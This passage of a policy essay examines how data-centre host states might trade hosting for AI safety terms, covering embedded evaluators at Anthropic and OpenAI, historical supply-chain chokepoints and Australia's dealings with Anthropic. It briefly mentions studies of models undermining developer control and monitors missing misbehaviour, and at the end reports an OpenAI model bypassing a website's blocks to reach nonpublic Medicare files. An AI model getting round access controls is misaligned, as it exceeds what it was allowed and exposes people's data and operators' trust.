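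METR had already been working inside Anthropic since August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. A data centre operator could have counted some of the training compute but couldn't have held the interviews.

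Readers can't check much of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the missing evidence, which had several plausible readings. A host's officials, with less training and no colleagues to ask, would probably have found the same files more confusing.

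There is some evidence that the access hasn't made METR timid. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of Anthropic's risk report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

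In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had argued in September that METR was no real check because it had too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR's disagreement over the threshold counts a little against the complaint about independence. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the inspectors regulators station inside big banks, but a bank has no power to remove its inspectors.

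OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) on tighter terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the visiting staff and decides on each request for more access, although Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer study of whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.

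| Evaluator | Team and time | What it can see | What it can't publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Details in agreed confidential categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Confidential details, and staff remarks that neither OpenAI nor other evidence confirms |
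| Transluce at OpenAI | Embedded staff, six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and transcripts | Confidential details and results on internal-only models |

The other two assessors, METR and Goodfire, have narrower subjects. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour that the company's monitors missed in its largest reinforcement-learning run, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

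Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but thought it fell well short of Altman's promise. So did many of the safety researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits on access could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. Apollo can at least explain those limits publicly, so a reader should be able to tell a clean result from an incomplete search.

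### Could a host demand the same?

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, tried to see what METR had seen. He wrote to Anthropic on 27 November 2026 to ask for the unredacted report on its research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing details could help other developers. White accepted that withholding them made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

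Britain has American data centres, many customers and a testing institute that Anthropic calls a valued partner, and its parliament still got a refusal. But a parliamentary committee has much less power than a government, and Byrne didn't link the request to data centres, so the refusal is weak evidence of what a host could get by threatening a site. Even Britain's own testers depend on Anthropic's goodwill. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to them, although they later tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release.

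A host state's own inspectors would have to work in San Francisco, because few of the relevant records and staff would be at the data centre. Washington could block them with an order like the one in June, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. A developer would also worry about the number of inspectors. If ten host states each sent a team the size of METR's, sixty foreign officials would be working in the developer's offices, and some might report to intelligence services.

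The host could ask for less and still gain something. A hosting contract could require the developer to keep independent evaluators, with agreed rights to see information and publish findings, and to warn the host before cutting their access. Washington would have less reason to object because the host's officials wouldn't see any secrets. A developer that already had evaluators would give up only its freedom to dismiss them, which is the weakness Gyges pointed out. A host has little expertise, but its control over permits and electricity could help protect an expert evaluator such as METR, which can't punish Anthropic for sending it away.

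The host could also ask the evaluators for a confidential briefing on the models running in its territory. OpenAI has already agreed to let a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board see Transluce's complete findings, which sets a precedent for sharing them with a few trusted readers. A foreign government would be much harder to trust with them. In the UAE, the briefing might go to Sheikh Tahnoon, whose company G42 has its own interest in how OpenAI builds its models.

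If a host copied OpenAI's current terms, it would get evaluators for a few months, and Transluce would not publish results on models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, so the host would probably want access that covered training and internal use as well. But most of that work may happen entirely outside its territory, and a developer could much more easily refuse questions about a model in Texas than about one running in Abu Dhabi.

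## Can the partner replace the host? Evidence from supply-chain chokepoints

A host can insist on evaluators or incident reports only while the developer can't easily move the work elsewhere. Several junior allies have controlled a chokepoint, a stage in a supply chain or network that others must pass through and can't quickly replace. Their experience shows how long a stronger partner takes to find a substitute.

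### Power over a hub

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how controlling a chokepoint gives a state power over others. Networks that carry money, data or goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. SWIFT, the Belgian bank-messaging cooperative, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank could hardly do international business without it.

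A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, as the US Treasury did with SWIFT's records in Virginia. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require laws and agencies that let the state give the hub orders, and a state may have these for one purpose but not the other. The United States, for example, could make internet companies hand over data but had no legal means of making them cut off whole countries.

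Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, which is close to what a host wants. But Farrell and Newman expect only a few powers, mainly the United States, the European Union and increasingly China, to benefit fully. They allow that other states may still be able to disrupt a network.

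SWIFT shows why a small state can't rely on a hub for leverage. In 2012 the EU ordered it to disconnect Iranian banks, as Washington wanted. In 2018 the United States abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran and the EU opposed the new American sanctions, but SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again because it and the banks that own it were exposed to American penalties. Washington prevailed against the wishes of Belgium and the EU, even though they had legal authority over SWIFT. So a junior ally gains power from a hub only if its partner can neither take control of the hub nor bypass it.

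A data centre is also less like a hub than SWIFT is. Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument goods that many suppliers sell and that need no shared network. Computing power is close to such a good because a developer can run the same model in Ohio or Norway, though few places can supply a gigawatt of it.

### Britain's consent and Belgium's uranium

Britain once had a say over the use of American nuclear weapons, wherever they were. At Quebec in August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that neither country would use an atomic bomb against anyone without the other's consent. Britain's later veto over Thor missiles covered only the sixty on British soil.

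Britain gained this right of consent because it had something the Americans wanted. A British committee had shown in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and British scientists went to work at Los Alamos, where the Americans built it. Britain also helped buy up the world's uranium. On 4 July 1945 its representative on a joint committee in Washington formally consented, without conditions, to the use of the bomb against Japan.

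Hardly anyone in Congress knew about the agreement. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the US from sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain. When leading senators learned the following year that Britain could veto the use of American bombs, they were appalled, and some wanted it removed before they voted for aid to Europe.

In January 1948, Britain gave up its veto over American use of the atomic bomb. It also let the United States take the Congo's entire uranium output for 1948 and 1949, although the two countries had been dividing the ore equally. In return, the Americans agreed to share information in nine limited fields.

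By then the United States could build bombs without British scientists, but it still wanted Britain's share of the uranium, which gave Britain some bargaining power. Britain settled for little because it needed American money. Its veto was also hard to enforce, because Britain had no physical control over American bombs and could not have stopped a president who ignored the Quebec Agreement.

Atomic cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had built and tested its own hydrogen bomb. Britain's expertise got it back into the exchange of secrets, but it never regained the right of consent.

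Belgium did better with a more ordinary request. The Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo held the richest known uranium ore and supplied roughly two-thirds of the uranium for the wartime bomb project. In September 1944 Belgium gave Britain and the United States first claim on the ore for ten years. They helped reopen the flooded mine and promised Belgium a share, on fair terms, in any commercial use of atomic energy.

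The promise was vague, and American secrecy law made it hard to keep. Belgium pressed the United States to honour it and in 1951 won an extra payment on the ore, which helped fund Belgian nuclear research. A 1955 agreement gave Belgium American reactor technology, and in 1962 it started up Western Europe's first pressurised-water reactor. By then the Americans had plenty of uranium from their own mines and from Canada and South Africa, and Shinkolobwe had closed.

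Belgium kept asking for money and technology while its uranium ore was still scarce, and got both. It seems never to have asked for a say over the bombs made with that ore. If it had waited until 1960, it would have had nothing to offer. A data-centre host whose contract vaguely promises "safety cooperation" would have a similar reason to make that promise specific before the chips aged.

### The machines only one firm makes

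ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Every leading AI chip depends on these machines. It is hard to imagine a stronger position in a supply network, yet American pressure on the Netherlands has grown since 2018.

That year, SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine. American officials lobbied the Dutch government, including Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and in 2019 the government let ASML's export licence lapse. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own sales of chipmaking tools to China and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. The Dutch agreed, and from September 2023 ASML needed a licence to export its more advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are a generation older than EUV.

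Washington then applied its own rules to some older ASML machines, on the legal basis that they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought those machines under Dutch licences. It regained the right to decide but applied much the same restrictions.

The Netherlands gained time. While the governments negotiated and before the rules took effect, Chinese companies bought heavily, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The delay was worth billions of euros, but it only postponed the restrictions Washington wanted.

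In 2026 Congress took up the MATCH Act. The bill would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). It would cover immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already delivered, and would give allies 150 days to align their own controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). By June, Dutch ministers had made two trips to Washington over the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

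In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill was still a proposal late that month. If Congress drops it, the Dutch protests may deserve some of the credit, but the Netherlands will only have kept a right to sell its own product, which is far less than a say in American policy.

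The Dutch have never publicly threatened to withhold EUV machines from American factories. Such a threat would hurt ASML, whose machines use light sources built in California, and would put a small NATO member in open conflict with the country that guarantees its defence. The Substack writer guywj concludes in *The Future's Not Set* that ASML yielded "almost no real-world leverage" and brought more American pressure, because the United States can also escalate in security, finance and trade. The evidence fits this conclusion, but the Dutch have spent these years resisting American demands, so nobody knows what they would have gained by making their own.

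### Taiwan and the factories in Arizona

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. The United States depends on Taiwan for these chips more than it has ever depended on any country that hosts a base or data centre.

Even so, Washington has been able to decide who may buy TSMC's chips. In 2020 it banned companies that used American technology from making chips for China's Huawei without a licence. TSMC needed American software and tools, so it stopped supplying Huawei that September, giving up a customer that had brought in about 14% of its revenue.

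The United States has also tried to reduce its dependence on Taiwan. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020, and Congress later provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories across the country, of which the government promised TSMC up to $6.6 billion. Volume production in Arizona began around the end of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. By March 2025, TSMC's planned American investment had reached $165 billion.

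Taiwan has slowed the move of chip production to the United States where it could. Its government makes TSMC keep the newest production processes at home. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested that half of the chips America needs should come from American factories, and Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, refused. But in January 2026 Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Washington cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%.

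So Taiwan got lower tariffs partly by giving up some of what makes it hard to replace. A host might do the same by helping a developer build a second site elsewhere. Taiwan's factories also give the United States a strong reason to want China kept out, which Taiwan could plausibly count as a gain even though no list of concessions would show it. But Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, and what Washington would do in a war is still uncertain.

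Taiwan has used chips to pressure a weaker country. In September 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there, and it suspended the restrictions two days later when South Africa offered talks. It has never publicly tried anything similar on the United States.

### Gas through Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia owned the gas and Ukraine owned the pipelines that carried most of Russia's gas exports to Europe. The two countries weren't lasting allies, but this case has an advantage over the others because economists have tried to measure how much bargaining power the pipelines gave Ukraine.

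*Investment Options and Bargaining Power* (Hubert and Ikonnikova, 2009) uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing the profit from a joint project. Each country's share is the average profit it adds by joining, taken over every order in which the countries could join one at a time. A country the others cannot do without therefore gets a larger share than one they can easily replace.

Suppose selling Russian gas to Germany earns a profit of 100. We can measure each country's contribution by averaging what it adds to the profit when it joins the deal first and when it joins second. With only the existing Ukrainian pipeline, neither Russia nor Ukraine can earn anything alone, so each adds nothing by joining first and 100 by joining second, for an average of 50. Now suppose Russia could lay a new pipeline under the Baltic Sea at a cost of 60. Russia could then earn 40 alone, so Ukraine would add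 nothing by joining first and 60 by joining second, for an average of 30.

| Russia's options | Russia | Ukraine | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pipeline through Ukraine only | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Could also build through Belarus, at a cost of 40 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Could also build under the Baltic, at a cost of 60 | 70 | 30 | 0 |

These figures are invented, but they follow the same pattern as Hubert and Ikonnikova's calculations for the real network. Russia gains more from the expensive undersea route than from the cheap one through Belarus, because Belarus would take a share. Hubert and Ikonnikova found that Nord Stream, a Baltic pipeline, strengthened Russia more than all its other options together, while competition between Ukraine and Belarus mattered little.

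In all three rows, Russia's option to build is enough to reduce Ukraine's share, even if Russia builds nothing. *Gas Pipelines and Power* (Hubert 2023, slides) went further and suggested that a pipeline could repay its owners through bargaining power even if nobody needed it to supply gas.

The transit country gets more when a bypass takes time to build. If the Baltic pipeline took four years to build and the bargain covered ten, Ukraine would get 50 a year for four years and 30 a year for six, an average of 38. Hubert and Ikonnikova compared their results with the transit fees and gas prices that Russia agreed with Ukraine and Belarus around 2001. The version of their model with building delays predicted the two countries' shares surprisingly well. They call this evidence somewhat speculative because it rests on a guess about what prices would have been without gas exports to the West.

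Ukraine's behaviour also gave Russia a reason to look for other routes. The two countries quarrelled through the 1990s over fees, debts and re-exported gas, and in January 2009 a dispute cut off the main route to Europe for two weeks. Slovakia and the Czech Republic had sold their sections of the pipeline to Western gas importers, and transit there never became an issue.

Nord Stream opened in 2011, and a pipeline under the Black Sea to Turkey followed in 2020. Gas transit through Ukraine fell from about 140 billion cubic metres a year in the late 1990s to about 42 billion in 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine let the transit contract lapse at the start of 2025, by which time Europe could manage without the gas, although Slovakia and Moldova suffered.

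### How long a substitute takes

| State | What it controlled | What the stronger partner did | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Scientists and half the Congo's uranium | Learned to build bombs alone and bought the uranium share | About 5 years |
| Belgium | Most of the West's uranium | Opened mines elsewhere | About 10 years |
| Netherlands | All EUV machines | Put pressure on the government and applied rules to American parts | No substitute yet |
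| Taiwan | About 90% of the most advanced chips | Paid for factories in Arizona | Over 4 years for the first factory, and still dependent |
| Ukraine | The main gas route | Built pipelines around it | About 20 years |

A data centre takes about two years to replace, or less if the developer starts before it has to leave. These allies were all harder to replace. Even the Netherlands and Taiwan couldn't direct American policy, so the UAE probably can't do so with one site.

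The comparison is imperfect, though, because these cases involved much larger demands than a host would make if it wanted only prompt incident reports from OpenAI. Washington wanted major concessions from the Dutch, and the Taiwanese wanted protection from a war. By the Shapley calculation, a host bargaining alone with a developer can expect about half of what the developer would lose by leaving. If that loss is large, half of it could be enough to secure extensive incident reporting.

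A host's share falls sharply if another host is just as good. If a developer can earn a profit of 100 with either of two hosts, the developer gets about 67 and each host about 17. A host can therefore ask for more when good sites are scarce. The United States has recently been making them scarcer, but also less valuable.

### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, President Trump told a White House news conference that American companies building data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax", and that he hadn't yet told his own officials. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he named a planned data centre in Finland and said his administration wouldn't allow it. He didn't explain how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it would start. He justified the tax by saying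 China would otherwise "take all of them", according to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Associated Press, 2026).

In September, Google announced a €13 billion investment in Finland, spread over four sites. Days later, Trump posted that he was "not happy" with the plan and wanted the company to change its mind, and he claimed that it found American permits too difficult to get (ServerNews, *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии*, 2026). He didn't name the company, but he almost certainly meant Google. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said he wasn't very worried (Suopanki, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*, 2026).

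Stan (2026) notes in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* that the White House published no policy that day. No order or bill seems to have followed by early December. Such a tax would probably need an act of Congress, and the Constitution forbids taxing exports. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and many won by promising to restrain data centres at home, so they may not want to force more into American towns. The administration could act sooner through chip licences, which it already controls.

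In the Carnegie model, opening a site a year earlier is worth about 5.5% of the site's value, so a tax of that size would cancel the benefit. A host that had relied on its speed for leverage would then have nothing left to bargain with, and its government would have no say in whether the tax was imposed.

The effect would differ for existing sites. If the tax applied only to new construction, OpenAI would pay more to replace Abu Dhabi with Norway, and the UAE's position would improve slightly. If it applied to sites already running, it would give OpenAI a reason to leave.

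The threat would probably fall hardest on data centres that serve nearby users. Reuters' *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026) notes that American companies such as Equinix and Digital Realty already operate abroad, and that some tasks, such as payment processing, need a site near the customers. A training cluster doesn't need to be near users and could be moved to the United States, so it is a weaker source of leverage for an ally.

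Trump also said that the United States would join a planned AI partnership with Australia, India and Japan only "on a limited basis", according to Stan. This makes Merchant's hope that Australia could become the first ally to host training clusters look less realistic.

### Opposition at home

American voters are pushing in the opposite direction from their president. The Associated Press reports that host communities across the country have turned against data centres. Brookings describes bills for statewide moratoriums advancing with bipartisan support, and governors considering new taxes on data centres' energy use. Long waits for grid connections also make building harder, although the United States still gets power to new sites faster than most countries.

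Developers are trying to get round both problems. Some build their own power plants beside their data centres, and Brookings says American developers are doing this faster than those in most other large economies. But these plants need gas turbines, which are also in short supply. The day before Trump's threat, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. If the House also passes it, American sites could open sooner, and foreign hosts would lose some of their advantage.

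Trump advised American towns to bargain instead of refusing. He said data-centre builders in Louisiana were paying teachers $50,000 to get a project approved, and that residents elsewhere were getting $10,000 each. If those figures are right, American towns have leverage as hosts, because a developer that needs a permit soon will pay for it. Towns have asked for money, lower bills and protection for their surroundings. There is little sign that any has asked how the developer tests its models, which suggests that a government wanting safety terms can't rely on local anger to get them.

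A federal tax on foreign sites and local bans on American ones would leave developers with fewer places to build, making the remaining sites more valuable. Foreign hosts gain most from a shortage of American sites if Washington doesn't interfere with them. *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) argues for global partnerships, the opposite of Trump's approach. For now, developers must plan without knowing which policy will prevail, and a host's promise of a quick permit is worth less to them than it was in October.

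### Drones over the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, in the opening days of the war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. According to Brookings, the attacks damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran targeted the Bahrain data centre because it supported American military and intelligence work.

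Data centres are hard to hide and easy to disable, since an attacker needs to hit only the cooling equipment, transformers or generators. Builders can put the sites underground, reinforce them or add defences against drones, but Brookings warns that these measures are expensive and may not stop a long campaign by cheap drones. A hosting agreement cannot guarantee that a site will be safe from a third country.

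The attacks made the Gulf less attractive but didn't drive developers out, even though a war is enough to erase the UAE's small advantage in the Carnegie model. Washington eased its chip controls on the UAE in July, four months after the strikes, and in November Epoch AI still expected the first part of Stargate UAE to open in December. Either the developers think the risk is manageable, or they had already committed too much to leave.

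The strikes probably weakened the host's bargaining position in two ways. A developer that fears losing a site will spread its work over several countries, which makes each of them matter less. The UAE also needs American air defence more than it did before, which makes a quarrel over safety tests riskier.

Brookings worries about an American commitment to defend foreign clusters, but that commitment would be a valuable concession to the UAE, which would probably prefer it to an audit right.

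Some of the lost business could go to safer places. *Google bets $15B on Finland as nation's president explains why* (Curto, 2026) reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Fox that Google had chosen the country for its cybersecurity, clean energy and growing AI industry. Nothing shows that Google had considered the Gulf instead. Finland also has a long border with Russia, so its appeal depends partly on NATO.

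### Bargaining together

If each chokepoint is too weak alone, the countries that hold them might have more leverage as a group. Leicht estimated that a coalition would need $500 billion to build a frontier AI lab outside the United States. guywj proposes a cheaper alternative, in which a coalition offers continued supply in exchange for access to frontier models. Both were responding to the June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. guywj draws on a list by Judith Dada in *The Economist* that includes Dutch lithography, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise.

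guywj argues that trying costs little. If the coalition collapsed, its members would have saved $500 billion and learned that the larger project would have failed too, since both depend on allies sticking together while Washington offers each of them a separate deal. If it lasted, the same institutions could later build the lab.

Western European governments have acted together once before over American technology controls. In June 1982 President Ronald Reagan banned European companies from using American technology to equip a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy all told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban that November. The pipeline ran through Ukraine and later gave Ukraine much of its leverage over Russia. Resisting the ban was easier in one respect than joining a chip embargo would be, because the governments were continuing sales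 they wanted to make, while an embargo would require them to give up sales.

In theory, chokepoint states that supply different essential inputs for AI chips lose bargaining power by forming a bloc, according to the Shapley value. If three such states and the United States all bargain separately, each gets a quarter of the profit, so the three allies get 75% between them. If the three form a bloc, there are only two parties, and the bloc gets 50%.

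Two interchangeable data-centre hosts get about 33% between them when the developer can play one off against the other, and 50% if they bargain as one. Hosts of compute therefore have more to gain from bargaining together than ASML's government does, provided that no third host undercuts them. For example, a group could agree that no member would accept a frontier data centre without independent evaluators and incident reports. Developers would then face the same terms in each member country, so they would have no reason to choose between members by looking for the weakest rules.

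The calculation leaves out retaliation, which is guywj's main reason for a coalition. The Netherlands gets far less than the quarter the calculation would give it, because Washington can threaten it over matters unrelated to chips. If five allies made the same demand, Washington would have to punish all five or give in. It would probably try to buy one of them off first, perhaps with a tariff deal like Taiwan's.

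South Korea and the Netherlands would be the most useful members of a coalition for safer AI, because both control supply-chain chokepoints and already have binding rules on developers, the Netherlands through EU law. They could ask for something Washington could easily grant, such as the right to receive serious incident reports within a day. But a threat to stop shipping memory chips over a late report would be hard to believe, because South Korea's chipmakers would lose their biggest customers if it were carried out. The coalition would be more convincing if it offered an incentive, such as priority deliveries for developers that accepted its safety terms. A buyer short of memory chips might well agree, and no government would have to threaten an ally.

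## What compute hosts have asked for and received

No such coalition exists yet. Governments have bargained one at a time, with developers or with Washington, and some of their agreements are public. Australia's are the best documented, because its government published its terms and then released internal papers under freedom of information law.

### Australia's Expectations

On 23 March 2026, the Australian government set out what it wanted from anyone building a large data centre. Its *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) cover the national interest, energy, water, jobs and local research. Builders should bring new clean power to the grid, pay their share of the connection costs, use water sparingly, train Australian workers, and give Australian start-ups and researchers computing time on favourable terms.

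In return, federal regulators will give priority to the proposals that match the Expectations most closely, and energy-intensive proposals that don't match will have to wait. The law firm HWL Ebsworth's *Australia’s new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* notes that the Expectations affect this priority but aren't legally binding. Delay is expensive in the Carnegie model, so this priority is valuable to developers.

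The Expectations make no requests about AI models. They ask operators to report openly and regularly on their water use, but have no equivalent for how developers test models or what happens when a model causes harm. The nearest thing to a safety term is a line asking operators to prepare for threats and to limit physical and digital access to authorised people, which would make model weights harder to steal.

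Many data-centre companies rent space to others and couldn't report on their tenants' safety tests, which could explain why the government didn't ask them to. But the government could have asked them to accept only frontier developers that publish a safety framework, much as it asked them to favour Australian start-ups.

### The memorandum with Anthropic

Nine days later, Industry Minister Tim Ayres and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a memorandum of understanding of about two pages (Australian Government, 2026). Its main safety clause is a phrase about "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute, aimed at a common view of what new models can do and how they could be dangerous. The clause has no main verb, so it doesn't commit anyone to a particular action, and it includes no timetable or list of models.

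The data-centre clause is firmer. In it, Anthropic supports the Expectations and "will align its Australian operations" with them. Australia's negotiators were evidently able to get a commitment worded this firmly from Anthropic, and the one they got covers power and water.

Neither clause is binding, because the two sides agreed that the memorandum would have no legal effect. They also agreed that it wouldn't give Anthropic preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. Anthropic could still get the priority that the Expectations offer to every builder, but under the memorandum's terms it couldn't get faster approval in return for working with the safety institute.

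The memorandum doesn't guarantee access to models either. Merchant wants Australia to seek such a guarantee in its memoranda with American developers. About ten weeks after the signing, Australians lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of Washington's June order, and the Australian government had no promise of access to invoke.

Anthropic (2026) went further in its own announcement, promising to share its findings on new models' capabilities and risks with the institute and to take part in joint safety evaluations. It also gave four research institutions A$3 million in credits for its models and said it was exploring investments in data centres and energy. A promise in a press release is easier to drop than a signed one, but the difference may not matter much because the signed text isn't binding.

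### Inside the negotiation

According to *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), the ministers' briefing for the day of the signing, Australia wanted to encourage Anthropic's investment, mark the signing, and stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Anthropic wanted to discuss Amodei's views on AI and opportunities to invest, and had another aim that the department redacted. The suggested messages for ministers begin with Australia's attractions as a place to invest. They mention safety once, alongside investment and research, as an area in which to "turn intent into action".

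The emails from March are mostly about data centres. Around 10 March, Simon Writer, an acting deputy secretary, asked Anthropic to discuss how the memorandum could recognise the Expectations, which were still in draft. Two days later the department agreed to send Anthropic the draft. On 13 March Writer sent a revised memorandum and a confidentiality deed, according to a second release, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Anthropic AI MOU* (2026). The department had also consulted Anthropic while developing the Expectations. Governments often consult companies on rules, but this consultation makes Anthropic's promise to meet the Expectations weak evidence of what Australia could have extracted.

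On 24 March, a week before the signing, an official suggested themes for a separate meeting on safety. An agenda for such a meeting sets aside an hour, with 15 minutes for Anthropic's testing and monitoring of its models and 15 for its dealings with governments, including "Reporting protocols for potential crisis impacting public safety". The department withheld the subject of another 15-minute item, citing national security.

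Australia raised incident reporting with Anthropic, or at least planned to, but apparently in a technical discussion alongside the negotiation. Nothing in the released emails makes either investment or safety conditional on the other. The two subjects were probably on the same list because both were part of the government's National AI Plan.

Officials expected the memorandum to work like a "head agreement", with more detailed agreements to follow, possibly including one on AI safety. A later agreement could contain a real audit right, but none seems to have become public.

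Some Australians think a formal trade is unnecessary. Ayres argued in a speech that when Australia secures investment, it also gets to "influence and train the models, better shape safety". The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia’s chance to shape AI’s future* gives a reason to expect this, arguing that developers with a substantial presence in the country would have stronger incentives to work with its safety institute. This is close to what James called bonding. Such cooperation could well happen, but a government that relies on it has nothing to enforce if the developer loses interest.

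### What Anthropic wanted from Australia

Anthropic also had requests. Amodei asked to meet Treasurer Jim Chalmers in April to discuss barriers to training AI in Australia, "particularly copyright reform", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026). By July, according to Stanciuc's *Australia AI copyright fight* (2026), AI companies were offering tens of billions of dollars in data centres in return for an exemption that would let them train on copyrighted work. The government had rejected such an exemption the year before, but Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that it was considering one again.

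In this dispute, companies openly used investment as leverage. Vernon's account of mining would predict this, because a company has the most bargaining power while it can still build elsewhere.

On 15 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would replace its voluntary approach to data centres with mandatory standards. Large sites would have to put as much power into the grid as they used, and the government signalled that artists and writers should keep control over the use of their work in AI training (Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres*, 2026). The government planned to introduce the legislation in early 2027, and Albanese said it was still serious about attracting frontier AI investment (Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*).

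Anthropic signed a lease two months later anyway. It will rent a planned 2.16-gigawatt campus on farmland about 250 kilometres west of Brisbane, according to two people familiar with the deal who spoke to Reuters, as relayed by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). The campus would have more than twice the capacity of Stargate UAE. Its Singaporean developer, Zerra DC, will buy renewable power and pay for the grid connection without passing the cost on to other customers. The first phase is due in 2027.

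Australia had asked for power terms very similar to these, so its Expectations may have worked. Australian voters care about their electricity bills, and the companies could meet the request by spending money.

The campus is mainly for inference, which doesn't depend on the copyright exemption as training does. By refusing the exemption, Australia may therefore have given up training, the more useful kind of hosting. In an interview with Walker, *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia* (2026), Janet Egan of CNAS discussed why training compute would give Australia more leverage than inference. The government wants training too, and Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reports that its cyber chief has pressed Anthropic and OpenAI on the subject.

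Anthropic is also a tenant in Queensland, so a shutdown would leave Zerra with empty buildings, much as it would leave G42 in Abu Dhabi. But the lease needs approval under Australia's foreign investment rules, and the treasurer can attach conditions, which aren't normally published. The approval is Australia's most direct opportunity so far to exchange hosting for a safety term, though such conditions usually concern matters such as security, data and tax.

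### Safety duties after a breach

Australia made its strongest safety demands after an accident. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines bypassed a website's blocks and reached nonpublic files on a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system. Albanese said the model hadn't obtained any personal details. The government commissioned a review in September, after OpenAI reported the breach.

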